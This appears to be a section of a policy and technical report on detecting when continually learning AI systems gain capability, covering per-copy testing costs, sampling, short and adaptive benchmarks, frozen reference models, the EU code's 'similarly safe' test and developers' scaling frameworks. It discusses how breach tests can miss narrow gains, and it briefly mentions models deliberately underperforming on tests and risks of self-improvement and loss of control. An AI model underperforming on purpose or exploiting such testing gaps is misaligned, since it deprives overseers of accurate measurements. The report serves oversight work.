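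Qin and colleagues tested this over six rounds of upgrades. When the system installed every upgrade immediately, it completed 72.9% of its tasks, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With the checks, it completed 67.4% and made no unsafe activations. Shadow deployment revealed 40% of the harmful changes that the sandbox alone missed, so a breach test run only in a sandbox might also miss some changes.

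None of the four checks measures whether a module has become too capable. A module could work with the existing software, obey every rule, behave predictably and be easy to remove, and still exceed a growth limit. A breach rule would have to require a comparison with the frozen reference before activation, and the version record would have to include the result. Recording the purpose of each update would also help, since Chen and colleagues warn that success in one setting does not mean an update is approved for wider use.

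In a simulation, rollback succeeded in 79.8% of the cases where a module's behaviour drifted after activation. About one attempt in five failed, even though the modules were versioned and the procedure was designed for recovery. An operator who relies on rollback to end a breach should rehearse it and have a way to shut down the whole system if it fails.

Rolling back one module instead of the whole system would preserve other useful updates, but removing a module can also make a system more capable. Voyager went from losing every game to winning every game when Ban and colleagues removed one skill. Testers should therefore compare the whole system with the frozen reference again after a partial rollback.

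## Assistants that learn separately for each user: the cost of testing every copy

An operator with one adapted system can afford to test it often, but an assistant that keeps a separate memory for each user becomes thousands of different systems, all descended from one approved version. Pacchiardi and colleagues rule out testing after every change for this reason in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. Measured prices of agent tests show how large the problem is.

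### What a full test would cost

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models as agents on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 task attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each.

Suppose an assistant has 10,000 users and a breach test has 500 tasks. If the developer pools everything the assistant learns into one central model, a weekly test costs $920, or about $48,000 a year. If each user's copy learns separately, the same test takes 5 million attempts a week:

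5,000,000 × $1.84 × 52 ≈ $478 million a year.

The frozen reference adds almost nothing to this cost, because all 10,000 comparisons can share its results. Testers could run it 20 times a week for $18,400, which would be worthwhile because any error in its score affects every comparison. They should host the reference themselves, because Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice while keeping its name.

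Costs per task vary widely around the $1.84 average. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) calculated median costs per task from the same leaderboard, ranging from $0.18 for competitive programming to $3.26 for a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. Those medians would put the yearly bill between $47 million and $848 million. Cost also depends on the scaffold. On a web navigation benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 and another cost $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two points. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of that benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

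These are the fees that outside customers pay, so a developer testing its own model would probably spend less. Prices also fall. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after release, and a cut of that size would reduce the $478 million to $96 million. But the cost could also be higher than estimated, because the estimate allows only one attempt per task, and more accurate agents tended to use more tokens on six of the nine benchmarks. Testers might save money by lowering the models' reasoning effort, since more effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. They would have to check that this didn't reduce the adapted copies' performance more than the reference's.

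Mistakes also get expensive at this scale. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard the results of customer service runs they had already paid for after discovering that the scaffold's built-in examples came from the benchmark. The same mistake in a test of all 10,000 copies would waste $9.2 million in a week, so testers should try each new test on a few copies first.

### Simulated histories and forecasts

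Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying how a system changes instead of testing every version of it. Before release, evaluators would put the system through long simulated histories in a sandbox. They could write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next. The system would learn from feedback as it would in real use, and evaluators would pause regularly to test it.

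The results would show how often ordinary use leads to dangerous abilities, and how easily an attacker could steer the system towards them. To include a breach test, evaluators would give each simulated user a fresh copy of the approved system and compare every later version with the frozen reference. With 100 simulated users, ten tests each and 500 tasks per test, the testing would cost $920,000 at $1.84 per attempt, a tenth of the price of testing all 10,000 real copies for one week. The simulated conversations would cost extra.

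After release, monitors would forecast each real copy's later abilities and tendencies from its current state and expected inputs. The monitors would be trained on sandbox records of what state each simulated copy was in, what happened next and how the copy then scored. A good monitor would also report its uncertainty and flag any copy that became hard to predict or seemed to be under attack. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one early example, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up within a conversation. Forecasts could help testers decide which copies to test, but they would be weak grounds for declaring a breach because they don't measure what a copy can do.

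Two obstacles could undermine both tools. The first is that small differences between copies might grow quickly, as they do in weather. A monitor then couldn't forecast accurately beyond a short period, and a clean result for one copy would be weak evidence about another that looks almost the same.

The other is that a system may have several stable end states, which mathematicians call attractors. An assistant's saved notes affect which notes it retrieves and what it writes next, so a pattern can reinforce itself. All 100 simulated users might produce harmless assistants even though a rare interaction history would lead to a dangerous one. Randomness might move an assistant out of a weakly stable state, but a user who rewards its behaviour in that state could make the state more stable.

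One pair of diverging histories is enough to demonstrate sensitivity, and one new end state is enough to show that the sandbox missed something, but no number of uneventful simulations can prove that either problem is absent. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that developers, though not obliged to, could make the problems less likely by choosing update rules that bring similar states closer together, by limiting how much experience a system accumulates, or by adding circuit breakers that pause or reverse learning when forecasts become unreliable.

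The same paper argues that filtering a system's outputs may not be enough, because the system could develop abilities that the filters miss or catch too late. It adds that developers already fine-tune and attack their models before release to see what they might do, but these tests leave out what a particular copy later experiences. In older research on online learning, testers could check a system after every step, but those systems learned only a few well-defined tasks.

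A harder objection is that perhaps every general-purpose system that keeps learning must face at least one of the two obstacles. Pacchiardi and colleagues concede this is possible and argue that only experiments can settle it. If the objection is right, simulation could still reveal some dangers, but overseers would have to rely mainly on measuring the copies people use.

### Testing a random sample of copies

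Testers can measure some of the copies and draw conclusions about the rest. If 1% of copies were in breach, the chance that 300 randomly chosen copies would include none of them is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

If 300 copies all pass, testers can be 95% confident that the breach rate is below about 1%. Testing 300 copies a week costs about $14 million a year, compared with $478 million for testing every copy.

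A rate below 1% still allows for almost 100 breaching copies among 10,000. If there were ten, each would have a 3% chance of being in the sample, and the chance of missing all ten would be

0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74%.

The testers would need to test about 2,600 copies, at a cost of $124 million a year, for a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten. Whether that is worth paying depends on the skill, because even one assistant that can break into hospital networks might matter, while ten that are unusually good at tax law may not.

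Repeated sampling helps if the gains last. If a new random sample of 300 copies is tested each week, the chance of having tested at least one of the ten copies reaches 95% after ten weeks. But any particular copy has about a 20% chance of going a year without a test. Testing the copies in rotation would reach each one within 34 weeks, but a developer who knew the order could prepare for the tests.

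These figures assume a perfect test. If it detects only 80% of breaches, the upper limit on the breach rate rises from 1% to about 1.25%. False alarms are a bigger problem. With a 5% false-alarm rate, about 15 of 300 unchanged copies would appear to have improved, or about 500 if testers examined all 10,000. If only ten of the 10,000 had really improved, nearly all the alarms would be false, so testers would need to retest the flagged copies before acting on the results.

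Testers can also pick copies that seem more likely to have gained a restricted skill, such as those belonging to security researchers. Suppose that 500 copies do security work and that eight of the ten breaching copies are among them. Testing all 500 would cover those eight, but the results wouldn't show how many of the other 9,500 were in breach, so testers would still need a random sample. Either method raises a privacy problem, because a tester who takes a user's copy also takes what it has stored. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a customer's billing record.

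### Shorter tests and their errors

Testers could give every copy fewer tasks instead of testing fewer copies. Cutting the test from 500 tasks to 50 would reduce the yearly cost to $48 million. If the tasks were chosen at random and the two versions' results differed on 13% of them, the standard error of the capability delta would be about 5.1 points, so a copy could appear to breach a 5-point threshold by chance alone.

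Researchers have tried to get more information from each task by choosing tasks carefully. If *p* is the chance that a system solves a task, a simple model from educational testing gives the information in the result as

I = p(1 − p).

The value of *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, but only 0.02 when *p* is 2%, so a task that almost every system fails does little to distinguish systems of different general ability.

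Ndzomga turned this into a simple rule of keeping only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. Across seven agent benchmarks, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, and the shorter tests ranked agents in nearly the same order as the full ones. Predicting the agents' actual scores was much harder with every selection method Ndzomga tried. R², a common measure of accuracy, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average score. With the best method for each benchmark, R² fell from 0.90 in the easiest setting to 0.65 for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds.

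A breach rule must take into account the size of a gain, because an unchanged copy would rank above its reference about half the time by chance. The rule must also work for agents that rewrite their own scaffolds. Ndzomga advises against using the shortened tests for claims about absolute capability and recommends a full run after a large jump in capability, but testers checking for a breach don't know in advance whether such a jump has happened.

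Adaptive testing goes further and chooses different tasks for each system. ATLAS, a method from Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, works as follows:

1. Researchers use the results of more than 3,000 models to estimate how hard each question is, how well it separates strong models from weak ones, and how often weak models get it right anyway.
2. The test starts with a question of average difficulty.
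3. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks at random from the five most informative questions left.
4. It stops once the estimate is precise enough, after at least 30 questions and at most 500.

At its strictest setting, ATLAS needed 41 of the 5,600 questions on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and its estimate of a model's full score was off by 2.0 points on average. On WinoGrande, another test of common sense, it used 70 questions and the error was 4.8 points. On a set of science questions, the average error rose from 3.2 points for models similar to those used in the first step to 4.4 points for models released later.

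ATLAS gives different questions to different models, so an adapted copy and its reference might have few questions in common, and testers would lose the benefit of a paired comparison. Because the copies share a reference, testers can solve this by running the reference once on every question in the bank, then comparing each copy with it on the questions that copy received.

*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measures how far apart two models must be before a short test ranks them correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, no method of selecting questions reached that rate for models less than 3.5 points apart. With about 250 questions, the methods could separate models 2 points apart, but so could random selection. Among 32 models of the same size, 51% of pairs were too close for a 25-question test to rank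 reliably, and an adapted copy may well be even closer to its reference. Ranking two models correctly is also easier than detecting a gain with few false alarms, so the minimum detectable gain would be larger than these figures.

### Errors that grow with capability

Many short tests fill in the missing answers with predictions based on earlier models. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods of estimating a full score on 19 benchmarks. The table shows the average error, in points, for three of these methods.

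| Method | 50 questions, models similar to earlier ones | 50 questions, stronger models | 200 questions, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Best prediction method for similar models | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Prediction with a correction for its own errors | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The method that worked best for similar models became the worst of the three when the new models were stronger, and quadrupling the number of questions barely helped. The corrected method also predicts the missing answers, but it checks its predictions against the answers it has and adjusts the total accordingly. It was still slightly better than a plain random sample at 50 questions and about equal at 200.

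In a breach test, the method would therefore be most likely to get the scores wrong for copies that have become much stronger, which are the ones the test is meant to find. Most copies will have changed little since approval, so predictions based on the reference and other earlier systems should work well for them. If a 12.8-point error were an underestimate, it would hide a gain of more than twice a 5-point threshold.

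*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) describes a related failure in choosing whole benchmarks. Researchers used older models' results to pick five benchmarks that should predict scores on the others. On one collection, the newest models scored far above the older ones, and no selection method predicted the differences among the newest models better than guessing their average.

Testers with a limited budget should spend it on running more tasks on each copy rather than on building a larger archive of old results. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tested a method that predicts a new model's benchmark scores from a few of its own results and the records of earlier models. Across 27 new models, a small evaluation of the new model improved the predictions more than adding more old models to the records did.

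### Narrow gains

Tasks that are good for ranking models can be poor at revealing a new ability. Suppose 20 of the 500 tasks involve one kind of break-in, and neither the reference nor any earlier system could solve them. One user's copy learns to solve 15 of the 20 and is otherwise unchanged.

| Test | Gain it would show |
|---|---|
| All 500 tasks | 3 points |
| 50 random tasks | 3 points on average, but zero in about a fifth of cases |
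| Only tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved | Zero |
| The 20 break-in tasks alone | 75 points |

Ndzomga's rule would remove all 20 tasks because their earlier pass rate was zero. The rule makes sense for a leaderboard, where tasks that everyone fails add only noise, but in a breach test a dangerous new ability would first show up on those tasks.

ATLAS would probably miss the gain too. Li and colleagues discard questions on which all models get nearly the same result, which would include any that no earlier model had solved. They also discard questions whose results correlate only weakly with a model's total score. If a few specialised models could do the break-ins but generally strong models could not, the break-in tasks might be discarded for that reason.

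Adaptive testing does have an advantage when a gain is broad. Li and colleagues describe two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande but received quite different ability estimates because one did better on the harder questions. If a copy gained correct answers on hard questions but lost as many on easy ones, its average score would stay the same, but ATLAS could detect the change.

Testers can avoid missing narrow gains by reserving part of every short test for each restricted skill, including tasks that the reference fails. Li and colleagues also recommend balancing the content of shortened tests. Giving all 10,000 copies a fixed block of 20 tasks every week would cost about $19 million a year per skill. But testers have to anticipate the right kind of break-in and replace the tasks before copies learn them from earlier tests.

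### Screening every copy, then testing a few in full

A two-stage design combines these methods. Every copy takes a short screening test each week, and those that seem to have improved take the full 500-task test. The full test should use new tasks so that lucky answers in the screening don't inflate the final score. Testers could also give the full test to copies that a monitor forecasts will improve rapidly.

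In the table below, the screening tasks are random, the versions disagree on 13% of them, and testers set the threshold so that 10% of unchanged copies go on to the full test. Costs are calculated at $1.84 per attempt, assuming very few real breaches.

| Screening tasks per copy | Yearly cost of both stages | Chance of flagging a 5-point gain | Chance of flagging a 10-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
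| 50 | $96 million | 38% | 76% |
| 100 | $144 million | 54% | 94% |
| 250 | $287 million | 82% | over 99% |

All three designs cost less than the $478 million for testing every copy in full, but they can confirm gains only in copies that reach the full test. The full test would detect a true gain of 5 points about 93% of the time. When a 50-task screening comes first, the chance of detecting that gain in a given week is 0.38 × 0.93, or about 35%.

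If the screening test uses a new random set of tasks each week, it may catch a copy that it missed earlier. A lasting gain of 5 points has about a 91% chance of triggering the full test at least once in five weeks. A screening test made only of tasks with middling pass rates would never flag the copy that learned the break-ins, because it would leave out the same 20 tasks every time.

To find such gaps, testers can run the full test each week on 300 randomly chosen unflagged copies, for another $14 million a year. If some of those copies are in breach, the screening test needs different tasks. But if only ten copies had learned the break-ins, a week's sample would miss all ten about three times in four. Even if one were sampled, it would show a gain of only 3 points on the full test and would pass under a 5-point threshold unless the testers scored the break-in tasks separately.

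## The European code and developers' frameworks: what size of gain triggers action

The 5-point breach threshold in earlier examples is invented, and no real rule seems to contain one like it. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, lets developers skip some duties for a model that is as safe as one already assessed. Developers show this partly with benchmark scores.

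The code is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. That chapter covers systemic risks, which are large-scale harms specific to the most advanced models. Every signatory must consider four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model, which explicitly includes risks from self-improvement.

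### How a model qualifies as similarly safe

The developer compares a new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time, so a model could be a safe reference for manipulation but not for cyberattacks. Appendix 2.1 of the code sets three conditions for the reference:

- It was on the market before the code's publication in July 2025, or its developer has completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
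- The developer making the comparison knows enough about the reference's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for a developer's own models. For another company's model, the developer needs everything that a full assessment would require, including the weights.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference's risks are unacceptable.

An early release date is a weak substitute for an assessment. OpenAI's o3 was on sale before July 2025, so it could be a reference without having been through the code's process, but it would be a strict one because newer models are far more capable. A developer today would probably choose a recent model that has completed the full assessment. The reference can therefore become more capable over time, but each change requires an assessment, not just a comparison with the previous version.

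Appendix 2.2 then sets three conditions for calling the new model "similarly safe or safer":

- **Risk scenarios.** The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- **Benchmark scores.** On tests of general abilities and of abilities specific to the risk, the new model's scores are all lower than or equal to the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially increase the risk.
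- **Known differences.** No known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and there is no other reason to think it is greater.

Only the condition on benchmark scores resembles a capability delta. A model with weaker safeguards or a new tendency to deceive could fail the test even if its scores had not changed.

The code gives no number for a "negligible" margin or a "minor" increase. The size of the margin matters because the new model has to pass on every benchmark. If a developer runs 20 benchmarks on a model that is exactly as capable as the reference, the new model will score higher on about half of them by chance. With no margin, the probability that it scores no higher than the reference on all 20 is roughly one in a million. For it to pass 95% of the time, the margin must be about 2.8 standard errors on each benchmark.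 That is 3.2 points if each benchmark has 1,000 questions and the two models' results differ on 13% of them, which is too large to call negligible. With that margin, a model that had truly gained 3 points on the cyberattack benchmark alone would pass more than half the time.

Developers must also add "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement errors and gaps in their knowledge of the reference. The margin of error allows a small measured gain, whereas the safety margin makes the test harder to pass when measurements are poor, which in effect puts the burden of proof on the developer. Suppose the AI Office treated gains below 3 points as minor, and the developer had to rule out anything larger with a 5% error rate on each benchmark. With 1,000 questions per benchmark, a model as capable as the reference would pass all 20 benchmarks only about 3% of the time. With 4,000 questions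 per benchmark, it would pass more than 99% of the time. But that adds up to 80,000 questions, too many for the "light-weight" benchmarks called for in the code.

The benchmarks may also be inadequate. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), by Prandi and colleagues, matched existing benchmark questions to the risks in the code. According to *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which organises benchmark results by the same risks, this revealed substantial gaps. A model could therefore score the same as its reference on every available test and still have gained an ability that none of them measures. Contamination can also hide growth. If the reference saw the test questions during training and the new model did not, the new model could be more skilled and still score no higher.

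A reference can lose its status, for instance if an incident suggests that its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another safe reference for any model that relied on it, or to carry out the duties it had skipped. Six months is a long time if the problem is a newly discovered skill at breaking into computers, but other parts of the code would require the developer to act sooner if the discovery undermined the case that the newer model was safe.

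### What the exemption lifts

For a similarly safe model, the developer does not have to:

- have independent outside evaluators test it during the risk assessment
- give outside evaluators free access to it after release
- send the AI Office an updated report every six months, which the code otherwise requires for a company's most capable models
- publish a summary of the report.

The six-monthly exemption applies only if the model is similarly safe for every risk the developer has identified. The developer still has to send the AI Office a report, justify the comparison in it, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents.

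A developer whose model fails the test loses the exemption but is not in breach, and can still release the model if a full assessment finds the risks acceptable. This makes the strict wording easier to defend, since a false alarm leads to some extra testing and paperwork. If a rule required a halt or rollback when a model failed the same comparison, the 3% pass rate in the example above would be unacceptable.

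The exemption could become more important as the number of advanced models grows. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but they noted estimates that hundreds of models would pass the AI Act's computation threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. Many of those models would be less capable than the leading ones, and outside testing of each one might reveal little.

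### Elicitation and later changes

The code requires developers to run the comparison benchmarks under its general evaluation rules, which refer to the elicitation standard in Appendix 3.2. Developers have to minimise the risk that a test understates what a model can do, including because the model deliberately underperforms. Elicitation must at least match what relevant attackers could manage and how people are likely to use the model, including the scaffold.

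The standard does not require equal effort in eliciting the two models' capabilities, so a new model that was elicited better than its reference could fail the comparison without any gain in capability.

After release, Measure 7.6 can require a new assessment and an updated report when the model's abilities or use change materially. It also lists other grounds for an update, such as serious incidents or near misses with a similar model, and improvements in testing methods. So a discovery about elicitation could require a new assessment of a model that had not changed.

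If a developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the problem. An assistant that learns from its users may fall under the looser deadline, because the developer did not choose what it would learn. A regulator could argue that switching on the learning feature was the deliberate change, but the code is unclear on this.

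Developers must also state in their reports the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting the risks would fail, and update the reports if one occurs. A developer could use a frozen reference checkpoint for this without any new law. It could state that its assessment no longer holds if the deployed system scores more than 5 points above the checkpoint on a named cyberattack test. The code does not require a condition this precise, but one would give the AI Office something to check.

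### Enforcement in 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Detailed rules on how the Commission gets access to models and appoints independent experts took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

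The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies, and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes this as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

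There seems to be no public case yet of a developer relying on the "similarly safe" test or of the AI Office disputing such a claim. This is only weak evidence that nobody has used the test, because the developer makes its case in a report to the AI Office and a successful claim removes the duty to publish a summary, so outsiders might never find out. METR (2025) included a section on similarly safe models in an example framework for companies to adapt, which suggests it expected some of them to use the test.

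A dispute would probably be about who decides what counts as a minor increase. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office has little power over the definitions behind the rules it enforces, because compliance still depends partly on providers' own criteria. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would reveal choices such as when a company stopped testing, without dictating them. For the "similarly safe" test, developers would disclose which benchmarks they picked, the margin on each and why they disregarded any increase. The AI Office could also define the terms itself. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it may issue guidance on the code's concepts and will review the code at least every two years.

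### Developers' triggers for new tests

Before the code existed, developers already had to decide when a model had changed enough to need new safety tests. Their early triggers used effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. For example, a model trained with three times the computation and algorithms three times as efficient has nine times the effective compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses this example to illustrate growth in a normal year, and treats 81-fold growth as a year of doubled progress. The table applies both rates to three early triggers.

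| Framework | Growth in effective compute since the last assessment | Fine-tuning since the last assessment | Time to reach the compute trigger at 9× a year | The same at 81× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | more than 2× | no set interval | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6× | 3 months | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 4× | 6 months | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |

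The beta version of OpenAI's framework also called for tests after a major algorithmic breakthrough. The fine-tuning intervals at Google DeepMind and Anthropic covered gains from later training, which adds little to the total computation. Reaching any of these triggers meant that the company should test the model again, but the triggers did not limit growth. The test results determined whether the model needed stronger safeguards.

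Anthropic's first policy set the testing interval at three months. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports that its last evaluations under that policy finished three days late because the teams were improving their elicitation. Some tests still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic concluded that the short interval had led teams to test often at the expense of thoroughness, and doubled it to six months. The episode involved one company and a small delay, but it shows how a very sensitive trigger can cause missed breaches as well as false alarms, because hurried testers may fail to elicit an ability the model has.

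The same policy had required a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning before a model with six times the effective compute could reach a danger level. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish this buffer and admitted that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates of how further training would affect performance.

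The current version of Anthropic's framework, in force since July 2026, does not use a multiple of effective compute as a trigger. The company publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. For models used only inside the company, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it identifies a significant increase in certain risks.

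A phrase like "significantly more capable" can cover improvements that a computation figure would miss, such as a better scaffold, but an outsider can't easily show that Anthropic has missed its own trigger. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the basic design principle of the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy and argues that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic now says that pausing while developers with weaker protections carried on could leave the world less safe, and it promises delays only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead.

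The AI Office takes a narrower view of clauses that let a developer advance because its rivals are deploying unsafe systems. It told signatories at a meeting in July 2026 that these clauses should apply only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) describes a change in the other direction, towards fewer absolute levels. OpenAI stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk, so a model can now improve across that whole range without changing category. OpenAI says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that one aim of the rewrite was to focus more sharply on the most important risks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a danger threshold,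 including small updates with unexpectedly large gains. It was still the basis of the company's approach in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the European code and Californian law. Google DeepMind also replaced its 2024 framework and had reached version 3.0 by September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025).

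Sometimes a company has to fall back on comparing models because a danger threshold is too hard to measure. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a report on sabotage risks for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This made Opus 4.5 a fixed reference, and a clear gain over it required a report without anyone having to decide whether the newer model was dangerous.

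Anthropic's current threshold for automated research depends partly on the speed of progress. One way to cross it is for progress to reach twice the expected rate and twice the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI, if automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. If other sources of progress slowed from ninefold to threefold growth a year and AI tools supplied another threefold, growth would remain ninefold. Under a July 2026 clarification, this would not cross the threshold, even though progress would have been much slower without the AI tools. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and has found this hard to put into practice. A frozen copy from a year earlier could help measure the total gain, but researchers would need other evidence to establish how much of it AI had caused.

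### Four ways to set a breach threshold

These documents suggest several ways to define a gain large enough to matter. An invented example shows their consequences. Two assistants take the same test of 1,000 cyberattack tasks, and experts have agreed that a score of 70% would be dangerous. Since they were approved, Assistant A's score has risen from 68% to 71% and Assistant B's from 20% to 32%.

The results for A and its frozen copy differ on 13% of the tasks, and those for B and its copy on 20%. Among the developer's earlier models, every fourfold increase in effective compute multiplied the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by 1.6. The four rules then give these verdicts:

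| Rule | Assistant A, 68% to 71% | Assistant B, 20% to 32% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of more than 5 points | No breach (3 points) | Breach (12 points) |
| Gain of more than 2 standard errors | Breach (2.6) | Breach (8.8) |
| Gain equivalent to more than 4× effective compute | No breach (about 1.5×) | Breach (about 6.5×) |
| Score of 70% or more | Breach | No breach |

A fixed number of points is the easiest rule to understand and check, but 5 points can mean different things at different levels. A rise from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the failures, while a rise from 90% to 95% removes half of them. The rule also doesn't account for how close a system is to being dangerous, so it misses Assistant A.

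A threshold set as a multiple of the measurement noise shows whether a gain is probably real, but not whether it is large enough to matter. With 250 tasks instead of 1,000, Assistant A's gain would be 1.3 standard errors and would pass. With 10,000 tasks, a gain of less than 1 point could breach the threshold. The rule therefore works better as a minimum standard of evidence alongside another threshold. The code's "negligible margin of error" has this role, although its meaning also depends on how large a test the AI Office expects.

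Effective compute puts different benchmarks on a common scale and partly corrects for limited headroom. In the example, a rise from 50% to 55% is equivalent to multiplying effective compute by 1.8, and a rise from 90% to 95% is equivalent to multiplying it by about nine. But testers have to estimate the relationship between scores and effective compute from a series of comparable models, and it may not hold for a new skill or a different kind of training. Anthropic's trouble with its sixfold buffer is another reason for caution.

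Testers would also have to calculate the multiple from performance rather than training records. The Darwin Gödel Machine's training records, for example, would show no growth, because its gain came entirely from new software.

Of the four rules, only an absolute danger level distinguishes Assistant A from Assistant B by the harm they could do. Signatories to the European code must define measurable danger levels for each of the four named risks, including at least one that the model has not reached. These levels are hard to connect to test scores because most describe what a person could do with the model's help, and experts may disagree about which score corresponds to that.

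An absolute level also loses the benefit of a paired comparison, because the system's score is judged on its own. The 95% interval for Assistant A's score runs from about 68.2% to 73.8%, so the test does not prove that it has reached 70%. The interval for the approved version, from 65.1% to 70.9%, also includes 70%, so that version may already have been dangerous when it was approved. The code requires developers to apply their danger levels with a safety margin, to allow for weak elicitation and later improvements. If the margin were 5 points, a score of 65% would require action, and the regulator would not have approved Assistant A without further safeguards.

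The right rule depends on what the law is meant to prevent. A ban on self-improvement would apply more clearly to Assistant B, provided the records show that the change was autonomous, while Assistant A matters more if the aim is to prevent dangerous cyberattacks. A rule could serve both aims by requiring an assessment when a model gains capability over the frozen copy and a halt when it reaches an absolute level of capability. The code and the early company frameworks already do roughly this, since a change in the model leads to new tests and the level of risk determines whether the company may go ahead.

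The permitted gain could also shrink as a system gets closer to the danger level. For example, the rule could allow a gain of half the distance between the approved score and the danger level, up to 5 points. Assistant B could then gain 5 points and Assistant A only 1. This matches the allowance to the danger more closely, but the test has to be much more precise where the allowance is small. Detecting a 1-point gain 80% of the time would take about 8,000 tasks if the two versions' results differed on 13% of them.

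### False alarms, missed breaches and graded responses

A low threshold catches more breaches and causes more false alarms. The best balance depends on what each error costs. If F is the cost of acting when there is no breach and M is the cost of failing to act when there is one, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a breach is higher than

F / (F + M).

Suppose a missed breach would cost £50 million, a needless assessment £500,000, and a needless halt £20 million in lost business and disruption to users. An assessment is then justified if the probability of a breach is above about 1%, and a halt if it is above about 29%. This assumes that either response is enough to prevent the loss, which is optimistic for an assessment, since somebody has to act on its findings.

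Now suppose that one update in 100 is a breach, and that the test detects 80% of breaches and raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless updates. After one alarm, the probability of a breach is

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 14%.

That justifies an assessment but not a halt. If a second test with new questions also raises an alarm, the probability rises to about 72% and a halt is justified. If a missed breach would instead cost £5 billion, a halt is worthwhile at any probability above 0.4%, so the operator should stop the system after the first alarm and run the second test while it is offline. Nobody can estimate such costs precisely, but the calculation shows why one threshold for every skill and every response would be a mistake.

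False alarms also use up skilled people's time. The code describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. In an earlier example, weekly tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 2.6 false alarms a year for an unchanged system. If each one led to a full 20-day evaluation, a team would spend 52 working days a year on false alarms. As alarms became routine, the team might also start to take real ones less seriously.

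The code avoids this by having developers start with lighter evaluations, which don't have to meet the full elicitation standard. Developers choose when to run them, for example after a certain time, a certain amount of training or an increase in users' access. If the results are worrying, developers broaden the tests or repeat the whole assessment. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, they must add safeguards, reassess the model and, where necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall it.

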